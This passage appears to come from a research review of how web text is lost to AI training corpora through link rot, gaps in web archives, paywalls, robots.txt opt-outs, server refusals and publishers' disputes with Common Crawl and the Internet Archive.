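| Domain name not found | 13% | 14% |
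| Other failures | about 5% | about 5% |

Only the missing pages and failed domain names are link rot, and together they make up 38% of the web pages and 36% of the PDFs. Another fifth of the records failed because the sites' current robots.txt files barred the program from requesting them, but many of those pages may still open in a browser. Among the records it was allowed to request, the program downloaded 45% of the web pages and half of the PDFs.

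Older links failed much more often. The program could download 19% of the web pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75% of those from the newest crawl, made in June 2025, fourteen months before the test. For PDFs the figures were 18% and 83%.

Successful downloads often returned text that differed from the stored copy. Only 5% of the web page records and 8% of the PDF records reproduced the stored text exactly, a strict test that a page can fail because of a new date in its footer. When only 80% of the five-word sequences had to match, the figures rose to about 9% for web pages and 25% for PDFs.

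The two formats fail to match for different reasons. Web pages change, as the studies of content drift suggest. PDFs mostly don't, and 56% of the downloaded files were byte-for-byte identical to the archived ones. But text recognition software can produce different text from the same file, and it reproduced the stored text for only 36% of the identical files. The PDF results are therefore better than the exact-match figure suggests for a developer who wants the facts in the documents.

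The German Academic Web's archive still holds all of the text behind the failed downloads. Idahl and colleagues say they may give named researchers temporary access to it, but only for noncommercial replication studies. A company or university that wants to train a model on the corpus has to rely on the live web, where about a third of the pages are dead. Better crawling would not add the missing text to training data, because the people who hold the copies can't safely share them.

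*MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025) collected 87 million distinct web addresses cited by Wikipedia articles in 50 languages and obtained usable text from about 25% of them. The other 75% includes many live pages, because the program gave up on a page after ten seconds and discarded texts of fewer than 100 words. Only 1.4 million of the addresses were also in FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus selected for educational value. The small overlap was partly inevitable, since most of the citations came from Wikipedias in other languages. Like RefinedGAW, the public version of MegaWika 2 omits the source text but includes a program for fetching it.

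Web archives can sometimes supply material that has disappeared from the live web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large image dataset, checked 1,000 addresses whose images no longer downloaded and found Wayback Machine records for 21.3% of them. For the dead pages in Pew's list, the figure was 62%. The samples differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a scanned manual or a technical drawing is less likely to have a surviving copy than the page that linked to it.

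### Scholarly articles

Scholarly publishing tries to prevent link rot by giving most journal articles a DOI, a permanent identifier that forwards readers to the article's current address. If the publisher moves the article, it updates the forwarding address. If the publisher closes, the DOI is useful only if somebody else has a copy it can point to. Publishers that register their DOIs with Crossref, the main registration agency for articles, promise to use their best efforts to arrange for such a copy.

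In *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Eve (2024), who works for Crossref, looked up 7,438,037 works with DOIs in the catalogs of eight archives that keep copies of journals, including the Internet Archive. He found 58% in at least one archive and 28%, just over two million works, in none. He excluded the remaining 14% because they were too recent, were not journal articles or had incomplete dates. Of the works he could classify, 32% were in none of the archives.

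The 32% figure describes publishers better than articles. Eve sampled up to 1,000 works from each publisher, so a publisher with 1,000 articles counts as much as one with several million. Small publishers dominate the sample, since all but about 380 of Crossref's roughly 21,000 members had publishing revenue below $1 million a year. These small publishers also preserve less. They made up nearly all of the 6,982 members that failed Eve's lowest standard, which was to have a quarter of their works in one archive. The share of all articles without an archived copy is probably well below 32%, though that figure may be about right for the journal of a regional geological society.

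Eve's method also misses some copies. He couldn't get the catalog of the French national library's digital collection, and he didn't count printed volumes in deposit libraries, authors' versions in university repositories or the pirate libraries that hold millions of papers. Because of gaps in the records, he sometimes couldn't match an article to an archive that held it. But the sample also excludes journals that never registered DOIs, and they seem unlikely to be better preserved.

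Most of Eve's two million works are probably what the Internet Archive calls "endangered" rather than "vanished." Eve checked whether archives had copies, not whether the articles were still online. A work with no archived copy may still be on its publisher's website, where Common Crawl can fetch it if the site allows.

An article can also be preserved but unavailable for training. Several of the archives he checked are "dark", meaning that they release an article only after its original source fails. Their copies protect future readers, but crawlers can't collect them before then. If a paywall or a robots.txt rule keeps crawlers away from an article for as long as its publisher exists, a copy in a dark archive adds nothing to training data during that time.

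### Sites that archives miss

The Internet Archive lists the main reasons why it can't copy everything. It has limited resources and often learns of a page too late. Some pages depend heavily on JavaScript, code that the browser runs to fill in the page after it loads, so a crawler may save the page without its content. Others are behind logins or paywalls, or on sites that block crawlers.

In *PixelConfig*, Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) wanted to use old Wayback Machine captures to see how websites had configured Meta's advertising tracker, so they first checked how complete the captures were. They sampled 1,000 of the 10,000 most popular websites and 1,000 websites of American hospitals and other health providers. For each tracker they found on the live sites, they looked for an archived copy of its configuration script from within a year. The Wayback Machine had one for 68.3% of the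 trackers on popular sites and 18.1% of those on health sites.

None of the sites Ghani and colleagues examined had a robots.txt rule against the Archive's crawler. They attribute the difference to how the Archive discovers pages, which favors sites with many incoming links. The test covered only 101 trackers on popular sites and 72 on health sites, and it looked at script files, not articles. Home page captures were no less complete for health sites than for popular sites. Still, the tracker result fits the gap between home pages and deep links, and missing scripts can also mean missing text, because some sites use scripts to load it.

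Common Crawl also favors well-linked sites and can leave out many others. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) took a sample of domains from Slovakia's .sk registry and checked whether the sites that responded were on a list derived from Common Crawl. Of 7,787 sites, 5,777 were not. Some of the absent sites are probably empty or nearly so, as many registered domains are, and others may appear in Common Crawl releases that the list didn't use. Blocking explains very little of the gap. Only 2.75% of the absent sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, though that was about eight times the share among listed sites.

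Audits that take their addresses from Common Crawl, including the recheck of Pew's general pages, leave out sites that the crawl missed. These sites probably have fewer archived copies, so the Wayback Machine is likely to hold a smaller share of the whole web's dead pages than the recheck suggests.

There is some evidence that Common Crawl is representative in its mix of languages and subjects. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* classified a random sample of one billion tokens from a 2025 release and found that it resembled the web as a whole, except that it had more German pages and less adult content. However, a crawl can match the web's mix of subjects while lacking most of the pages on each one. For example, if it held one in five of the web's pages about medicine and one in five about sport, the two subjects would still be in the right proportion.

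Paywalls also leave a gap that the mix of subjects wouldn't reveal. *Infini-News* (2026), which makes 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive searchable, reports that the archive lacks premium outlets' paywalled articles. It also reports that monthly article counts dropped from about mid-2023, when many publishers began to bar Common Crawl's crawler. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has checked it outlet by outlet.

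Pages behind a login are even harder to count. A members-only forum for people who repair pipe organs may hold twenty years of detailed answers, but crawlers won't list its addresses. None of these audits can estimate how much text such sites contain or how much of it disappears each year, because that would require records from the people who run them.

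## Surveys of crawling restrictions

Since 2023, several research teams have downloaded robots.txt files from thousands of sites and recorded which crawlers each site bars. These files are public, whereas outsiders can't count what is behind a login. The share of sites with restrictions ranged from less than 1% to 60%, mostly because the teams chose different sites. Much of the remaining difference comes from how they defined a restriction.

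A new rule in robots.txt leaves earlier copies alone, but later models lose whatever the owner publishes or corrects from then on.

### Large sites and small ones

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using robots.txt files up to April 2024. They counted a site as restrictive if it closed all its pages to at least one of a group of crawlers, which included those of five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, 26.5% were restrictive, as were 38.4% of the top 100, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of the domains that all three corpora share.

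Sites that restricted crawling supplied only 5.0% to 6.6% of the tokens in each corpus, because about half of the text came from personal and organizational websites, which rarely did so. The 28% figure in the paper's abstract is the restricted share of tokens on C4's largest domains, not in C4 as a whole.

Almost all of these rules were new. In mid-2023 restrictive sites supplied about 1% of the tokens. That August OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, tracked the response using the HTTP Archive, a project that records technical details of about 12 million websites. The number of sites naming GPTBot in their robots.txt files went from zero to almost 125,000 within the month and reached 578,000 by November, though some of these sites named it to allow it.

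*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, is the widest survey of popular sites for 2025. It found that 10.6% of the million sites Chrome users visit most fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. It also found that 4.0% of sites blocked Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, and few owners would do that to stay out of a language model. Up to four points of the 10.6% may therefore come from sites that block all crawlers rather than AI crawlers in particular.

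Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) excluded such blanket rules in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They followed 40,455 consistently popular sites until October 2024, when 12% to 14% of the most popular group and 8% to 10% of the others barred at least one AI crawler by name. The share had stopped rising in the most popular group, and 484 sites had dropped their rules against GPTBot, many after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Such a deal opens the text to one company, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list several newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, that admit OpenAI's crawlers and bar other AI crawlers.

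News sites have by far the highest blocking rates. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades news outlets for accuracy and political slant. Of 3,179 reputable news sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of 493 misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, using the same organization's ratings, found that only 34.2% of 3,668 outlets blocked GPTBot, but their sample included both reliable and unreliable outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, close to the 60.0% in the other survey.

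Companies that want customers to find them rarely block training crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 18 of them, or 3.2%, blocked a training crawler. More than four in five didn't mention AI crawlers. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of businesses' visibility in AI answers, though they fixed their method before collecting the data.

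### Which crawler the rule names

A site owner who wants to keep AI companies out has to list their crawlers one by one, and most lists are incomplete. The table gives the share that fully bars each crawler, measured in tokens in one column and in sites in the other, so only the crawlers' rankings can be compared across the columns.

| Crawler | Tokens on C4's 2,000 largest domains, April 2024 (Longpre and colleagues) | Top million sites, August and September 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
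|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Google, for AI training | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google Search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Common Crawl is among the most often restricted crawlers, although it trains no models. In the 2024 audit, sites that restricted any crawler in the group restricted Common Crawl 83.4% of the time and Meta's crawler 52.2% of the time. Small developers and university researchers who depend on Common Crawl therefore lose access to pages that Meta can still collect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that many site owners don't know about the less prominent crawlers or can't keep their robots.txt files up to date.

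Some rules name the wrong crawlers. In the same audit, 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't own, but not ClaudeBot, which it runs. Blocklists also go out of date quickly. According to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025), ByteDance's Bytespider fell from 42% to 7% of AI crawler traffic in the year to May 2025, while GPTBot rose from 5% to 30% and a new Meta crawler took 19%. An owner who wrote a careful list in early 2024 could have missed the Meta crawler.

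### Five national webs

All of these samples lean toward sites that somebody considers important. *Who sets the consent signal?*, by Marcin Lawenda (2026), uses a sample much closer to the ordinary web. Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's releases of July to September 2026, added Polish domains from other sources, and crawled them all in October. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3%) had opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

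Opt-outs have legal force in these countries. European copyright law allows anyone to mine text that is lawfully accessible online unless the rightholder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Lawenda counted rules that name an AI crawler and bar it from the whole site, along with other machine-readable signals and plain-language statements in a few standard files. Including blanket rules, which Lawenda left out, would have raised the rates to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

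Popularity matters as much here as in the other surveys. Only 0.70% of German sites opted out, compared with 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, so the rate for popular sites greatly overstates opt-outs across the German web.

The Czech and German rates differ mostly because of one company, Shoptet, whose software runs many Czech and Slovak online shops and writes their robots.txt files. When Lawenda's statistical model accounted for each site's platform, the gap between the two countries shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. Poland's rate of 2.08% is also partly due to how Lawenda built the list. The rate was 1.32% for the part of the list that came from the same three crawls as the other countries' lists.

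Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars it rarely appears in a list of sites it has visited. To see how much this distorts opt-out rates, Lawenda used the random sample of Slovak domains described in the section on audits. Sites missing from the list were about eight times as likely to bar the crawler as listed sites. Other opt-outs were about equally common, at 2.59% of listed sites and 2.03% of missing ones. In all, 2.94% of listed sites, 4.78% of missing sites and 4.30% of the whole sample had opted out.

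The Slovak opt-out rate falls by about a third, from 4.30% to 2.94%, when it is measured only on sites in a list derived from Common Crawl. Lawenda concludes that such lists miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, but the list missed roughly 276 of the 335 sites with an opt-out, because three quarters of the sites in the sample weren't on it. Nobody has checked how far off the rates are for the other four countries, because their registries don't publish their domains.

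### Who writes the rules

Lawenda also asked who had set each opt-out, by comparing the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use. Across the five countries, a platform's or host's default accounted for between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs. Shoptet's default is a single line:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, introduced Content Signals as an addition to robots.txt in September 2025. A Content-Signal line states whether others may use a site's pages for search, as material for AI answers, or for AI training. It doesn't restrict which pages a crawler may fetch. Common Crawl could therefore copy a Shoptet shop without breaking any path rule, and a developer who used the copy would have to check for the signal separately.

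Archived copies show that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and mid-September 2026, so thousands of opt-outs probably came from one software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its shops have the block.

Far fewer owners use an opt-out that they have to switch on themselves. The website builder Squarespace offers such a setting, and 0.19% of its sites in the five countries use it. Cloudflare maintains a robots.txt file for customers who request it, and between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites on its network use it. The file bars Common Crawl, which explains why 46 of the 47 Slovak sites that use the file were missing from Common Crawl's list.

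The remaining files match no template and no other site's file, so they are the most likely to reflect a deliberate choice. They account for 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany. But Lawenda classed 43% of these files as machine-generated, and after a stricter comparison, only 0.23% to 0.44% of all sites had an opt-out in a file of their own. On this evidence, fewer than one site owner in 200 wrote the rule that keeps AI training crawlers out. European law has not yet settled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

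Owners who object to crawling may not use these settings because they don't know about them or can't change them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of that group, 75% said they would probably use it after reading a short explanation. The team then examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on hosting services that don't let customers edit the file. One small host, Carbonmade, barred AI crawlers from all its customers' sites. Squarespace let customers bar them with a simple button, which 49 of its 293 artists had used.

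A small site that blocks a crawler to avoid training may also disappear from search results, because some crawlers have more than one purpose. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, notes that such crawlers made more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify. Google and Apple avoid this problem with names that belong to no real crawler, such as Google-Extended. A site that blocks Google-Extended opts its pages out of Google's training, but Google's search crawler can still fetch them.

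Some restrictions contradict what the site's owner wants. A message to an Internet standards mailing list, *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, describes a rule that kept crawlers away from public-domain material on the Library of Congress website. According to the message, the rule wasn't the library's policy, and a deputy librarian tried and failed to have it removed. This is one person's account, but it fits a common pattern in which a technician adds a rule to solve a temporary problem and nobody removes it.

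### Refusals that leave no trace in robots.txt

A server can refuse a crawler, usually with a 403 code, regardless of the rules in its robots.txt file, so surveys of those files can't detect such blocking. Liu and colleagues requested the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. In October 2024, 1,433 sites (14%) responded differently to the browser and the crawlers. Only 35 of them had a rule against those crawlers in robots.txt. Another 15% of sites refused the test program under every name it used, so the true share could be higher.

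Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, both in robots.txt and at the server. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites refused the two Anthropic crawlers at the server, and nearly half of those also had matching rules in robots.txt. Among misinformation sites, 9.8% refused the crawlers and almost none had matching rules. Checking robots.txt alone therefore makes misinformation sites look more open than they are.

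The best evidence for small sites comes from Common Crawl's records. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched the November and December 2023 crawl for explicit refusal messages from sites whose robots.txt files allowed the crawler. They found about 800,000 sites that sent such messages, 1.68% of the crawl. Around 80% of these sites refused every request.

Newfold Digital, a group of web hosting companies, was responsible for most of the refusals because it had set a rule against Common Crawl's crawler. About 70% of the refusals came from ModSecurity, a widely used security program, and 92% of those were on Newfold's servers, affecting more than half a million sites. If the retired engineer had rented space from one of Newfold's companies, Common Crawl would have recorded only an error message even if his robots.txt file allowed every crawler, and he would have had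 no obvious way to find out.

The 1.68% figure predates most of the blocking tools aimed at AI. Cloudflare introduced a one-click option to block AI bots in 2024, and that October it was on at 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites that Liu and colleagues could test. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owner of each new domain whether to block AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's. None of these surveys measured how many owners have said yes, but the current share is probably well above 1.68%.

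### Whether crawlers comply

Rules in robots.txt only keep text out of training data if crawlers obey them. Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting, and seven obeyed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, visited once without reading the file, although it had complied when the researchers triggered it.

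Third-party tools complied with robots.txt much less often. Of 23 crawlers used by third-party apps in ChatGPT's store, one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. These tools fetch pages to answer users' questions, so they have little direct effect on training corpora, although a company that trains on its users' chats could still collect the text from those chats.

The test covered two small sites and could identify only crawlers that gave their real names or came from known addresses. Mehri and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which bots complied less with stricter rules. Still, it is reasonable to treat a full robots.txt ban as a real loss of text for the crawlers that feed most known training corpora.

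Sites also restrict crawling through their terms of service, which automated crawlers mostly ignore. Longpre and colleagues estimated that 43% to 53% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Lawenda looked for terms that specifically reserve rights over text mining or AI training and found them on fewer than one site in a thousand. Most of the difference is probably because the first survey counted general bans on automated access and the second did not.

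### How many specialist sites are closed

None of the surveys sorted sites by their authors' expertise, and the few figures by subject use broad categories. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.0% of popular education sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites and more than 14% of news and entertainment sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 8,419 valid robots.txt files and counted sites that name an AI crawler in any "Disallow" rule, even one that covers a single folder. These made up 64% of newspaper sites, 49% of publishing sites, 26% of distance learning sites and 22% of wellness sites. Zyte sells web scraping services. Its list covers only the 15 subjects with the highest rates, so the rates for fields such as engineering or law may be lower.

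Most small specialist sites seem to allow crawling. In the Slovak random sample, 166 of 7,787 sites, or 2.1%, barred Common Crawl by name. Server refusals would add perhaps another 2%, if the 2023 figure holds there. Common Crawl's list missed far more sites for other reasons, so for someone like the engineer, being overlooked is a much greater risk than a ban.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled addresses from the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu and checked whether Common Crawl could still fetch them. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that barred its crawler by August 2025. The share for the whole corpus is likely to be lower, because the sample covered only domains among the million most popular, which restrict crawlers more than others do. The old text is still in the corpus, but developers can't get current versions of those pages from Common Crawl.

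So far the average page hasn't become less educational. In the same study, the share of FineWeb's tokens that scored high enough for the educational corpus rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward. But the score rates each page separately, so the share wouldn't fall if introductions to fluid mechanics replaced the only site that documented a particular pump.

The survey figures also largely miss rules that cover only part of a site. Most of the surveys report their main rates for bans on a whole site, and the startup survey checked only six common addresses on each site, such as the home page and the blog. The engineer's file, which keeps Common Crawl out of his folder of drawings, would not count as a restriction by any of these measures. When a research program tried to download the German university corpus again in August 2026, robots.txt blocked it from about a fifth of the records,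 a far higher share than the opt-out rate for German sites. Few site owners would have listed that program by name, so most of those rules were probably general ones, perhaps covering only certain folders.

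## Case reports of paywalls, blocked archives and closed sites

A robots.txt rule shows that a site turns a crawler away, but not why the owner wanted that or what happened to pages that crawlers had already copied. Reports on individual publishers give some of those details. A paywall can keep an article out of a crawl from the start, while a removal demand targets copies that already exist. Blocking the Wayback Machine removes almost nothing from today's training data, but it may mean that no copy remains once the original page is dead.

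### Journal articles behind paywalls

If the retired engineer had written up his sorter repairs for an engineering society's journal, an editor would have checked the article and the publisher would have registered a DOI, so it would probably have outlasted his website. But unless somebody paid to make it free to read, crawlers would have found only the abstract, which might mention belt tension without giving any values.

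Most scholarly articles are not free to read. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 28% of all journal articles were free. The share was 45% among articles from 2015, the latest year they covered, so older articles were less likely to be free. Publishers have made many more new articles free since then, but this does little to open up older papers.

Publishers can sell AI companies access to content that crawlers can't fetch. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its content. Informa argued that its material would make AI systems more accurate and that the contract limited how much text they could reproduce word for word. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they had learned of the deal from the news and had no way to opt out. Wiley, another large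 academic publisher, said the same year that AI licensing deals would bring in about $44 million, without naming the buyers.

After a deal like this, the buyer can train its models on articles that no open corpus contains. Two models of the same size might give different answers about the engineer's belt tensions only because one developer had a contract with the engineer's publisher, and outsiders would have trouble finding that out.

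Authors can also post a free version of an article in a university repository. This has limited benefit for open corpora because these versions are usually PDFs, which Common Crawl rarely collects.

### Paywalled news in Common Crawl

News sites often use a softer paywall than journals do. The server sends the whole article, and a script in the reader's browser hides the text from anyone without a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler stores what the server sends and doesn't run the script, so it gets the full article. A hard paywall keeps the text on the server until the reader logs in, so the crawler gets only the opening lines.

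On November 4, 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation of Common Crawl by Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land's summary, the archives held millions of paywalled articles, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had trained models on Common Crawl's data. Reisner also wrote that the organization appeared to be lying to publishers about what it was doing.

Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method to evade restrictions. The denial is compatible with most of what Reisner found, because the crawler can take only what a server sends to an anonymous visitor, and many news sites send the complete article. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a blog commentary on the investigation, points out that publishers could have used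 harder paywalls. But a soft paywall helps publishers, since search engines can read the whole article and send readers to it.

Common Crawl was accused of lying about removing articles. It had agreed to take out articles from the New York Times and from Danish publishers, but *The Atlantic* reported that both sets of articles were still available. Skrenta said that published crawl files can't be edited without breaking their integrity.

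Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. Each file holds many thousands of pages one after another, and a separate index lists each page's file, starting position and length. If Common Crawl cut a 20,000-byte article from the middle of a file at a publisher's request, every later page in that file would start 20,000 bytes earlier than the index indicates, and programs using the index would read the wrong bytes. Overwriting the article with filler of the same length would keep the positions right, but the file would no longer match its checksum, a short code that lets users confirm that their copy is identical to the original.

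The size of Common Crawl's archive makes this worse. A large publisher's articles are scattered across many files in each of dozens of releases, and the October 2026 release alone contains about 400 terabytes of uncompressed content.

Common Crawl could still remove pages by rewriting the files and publishing a new index, but this would be expensive. Instead, according to Skrenta, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. He added that a search result of "no captures" reflects how the index works, not what the files contain. A publisher that searches for its articles and finds none could easily conclude that they are gone, but a developer who downloads the whole release still gets them.

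The opt-out registry, which Common Crawl began publishing in September 2025, has a similar limit. Many people who use the data don't know about the legal requests Common Crawl has received (Common Crawl, 2025). They can learn about the requests from the registry, but they still decide what to do about them.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a list of demands, published as *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026). It asked Common Crawl to delete articles whenever a publisher requests it, to forbid the use of its archive for AI, and to warn users of the registry that such use breaches its terms. The Alliance wrote that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier without result, and noted that Common Crawl's terms reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time.

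The two sides also disagree about funding. The Alliance calculated that more than 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024 came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta had described the AI companies' donations as a small fraction of Common Crawl's operating needs and had written that no donor controls what it collects or removes.

Press Gazette reported in June that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes its lawyers' view that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and that Common Crawl should therefore need permission before it copies anything. They also wrote that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and then, after long delays, that the cost of the technical work prevented it. Skrenta declined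 to comment on the letter. He had earlier told *The Atlantic* that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* notes that he supports new technical standards for stating crawling preferences, which would still leave it to the owner to object.

These disputes matter for specialist knowledge because the Alliance's list of domains covers much more than news. It includes magazines on fly fishing, woodworking, quilting and gun dogs, a farming site, and dozens of small-town newspapers that may hold the only written account of a county's zoning fight. It also includes GameFAQs and every subdomain of Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias. Volunteers wrote most of the content on those two sites, but the owner requested the opt-out. Shoptet likewise made the choice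 for its merchants through its template.

Complying with every demand would barely change the size of a corpus, because millions of articles are a small share of an archive that grows by about two billion pages a month. But the corpus would lose facts that appear only on the listed sites. The loss would affect some developers more than others. People Inc., which owns the woodworking and quilting magazines, licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024 under its earlier name, Dotdash Meredith, while a university team that relies on Common Crawl has no such contract.

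### News publishers and the Wayback Machine

Reddit was among the first large sites to act against the Internet Archive over AI. In August 2025 it blocked the Wayback Machine from collecting its discussion threads, comments and user profiles, leaving only the home page open. Reddit said AI companies had used the Wayback Machine to get data they couldn't take from Reddit directly. It also had a commercial motive, since it sells access to its data to Google and OpenAI. The threads include a great deal of specialist discussion, such as beekeepers comparing mite treatments and machinists asking about discontinued lathes.

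The New York Times followed in late 2025 with what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block". The phrase suggests the newspaper's servers refuse the Archive's crawler, which is stronger than a request in robots.txt. A Times spokesperson, quoted in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, said AI companies were using Times articles on the Archive to compete with the newspaper, in violation of copyright law.

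The Guardian chose a milder measure. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), it lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but keeps Guardian articles out of the Archive's API, which programs use to request data, and out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs, told reporters that the API would be an obvious place for an AI company to get a ready-made database of articles.

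The Guardian's choice is much better than the Times's for anyone who needs a page decades from now. If the Archive keeps what its crawler collects, the Guardian could lift the filter and the articles would reappear, whereas the Archive can't recover a Times article that it never copied.

In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites and found that 241 of them, in nine countries, barred at least one of four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive. About 80% of the 241 sites belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States.

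By May the number had risen to 382, of which 342 were local news sites. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, report that the sites now included many owned by McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The rise of 141 overstates how many owners changed their minds in those months, because the reporters also added crawler names to their list and checked sites outside the original database. For the same reason, dividing 382 by 1,167 would not give a valid rate.

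Some of the blocks may have no effect. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine doesn't use three of the crawler names that publishers commonly bar, including "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". The reporters still counted that name because publishers bar it believing it belongs to the Archive. The figure of 23 major news sites, which Fortune (2026) and others repeated, comes from a separate analysis of sites that bar "ia_archiverbot", another name on Graham's list. These numbers are better evidence of what publishers want than of what the Archive has lost.

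Graham replied to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), calling their concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He wrote that the Wayback Machine is meant for human readers, and that his staff limit how fast anyone can request pages and watch for new patterns of scraping. The Archive's terms also allow use only for scholarship and research. A publisher might answer that it can't control how well these measures work, and that it, not the Archive, will lose income if a scraper gets through.

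Nobody has publicly shown that an AI company harvested news articles from the Wayback Machine. By May, no news publisher had confirmed a case to Nieman Lab, and Deck said in an interview quoted by the Internet Archive that many had acted out of fear of "proxy scraping" rather than on direct evidence. The Times and Reddit have both said that AI companies take their content this way, but both have a commercial interest.

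There is better evidence that archived pages have ended up in training data. The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found material from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. That could happen without any company deliberately scraping the Archive, because many web pages link to Wayback Machine copies and a general crawler can follow those links and collect the copies. This route supplies little text compared with the bulk files that Common Crawl gives away, so blocking the Archive probably protects publishers very little from AI training.

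Blocking the Wayback Machine harms readers. Deck and Tameez quote B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news and relies on archived articles from outlets that have since closed. Publishers also depend on the archive. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times telling him that the Wayback Machine had material the newspaper couldn't find in its own archives.

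The blocks may also reduce the number of pages the Archive saves from other sites, because its crawler can find those pages by following links in the articles it copies. A local paper that covered the engineer's collection might have been the only well-connected site that ever linked to his notes.

### Salon and its forum

The online magazine Salon announced on November 5, 2026 that it would stop publishing after 31 years. *Goodbye, Salon* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the magazine's explanation that the economics of independent digital journalism had changed and its publishing model was no longer sustainable.

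A week later the Internet Archive announced that more than 250,000 Salon articles were available in the Wayback Machine. According to the Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* (2026), the copies go back nearly three decades and cover the two web addresses Salon used before moving to salon.com in 1999. The Archive also released an experimental tool, Salon Explorer, for browsing the work of more than 20,000 writers.

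*Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) reports that at the end of November it was still unclear how long the articles would stay on Salon's own site. If the owner stops paying for the domain, hundreds of thousands of links could break on the same day. A link rot survey would show a severe loss, but readers would still have the Wayback Machine's copies and developers would have Common Crawl's, which are probably numerous because the site is so widely linked.

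The Archive gives no total for everything Salon published, so the 250,000 figure can't be used to work out a survival rate. The archived material is also of little use to a developer, because Graham's staff work to prevent the bulk downloading that training would require.

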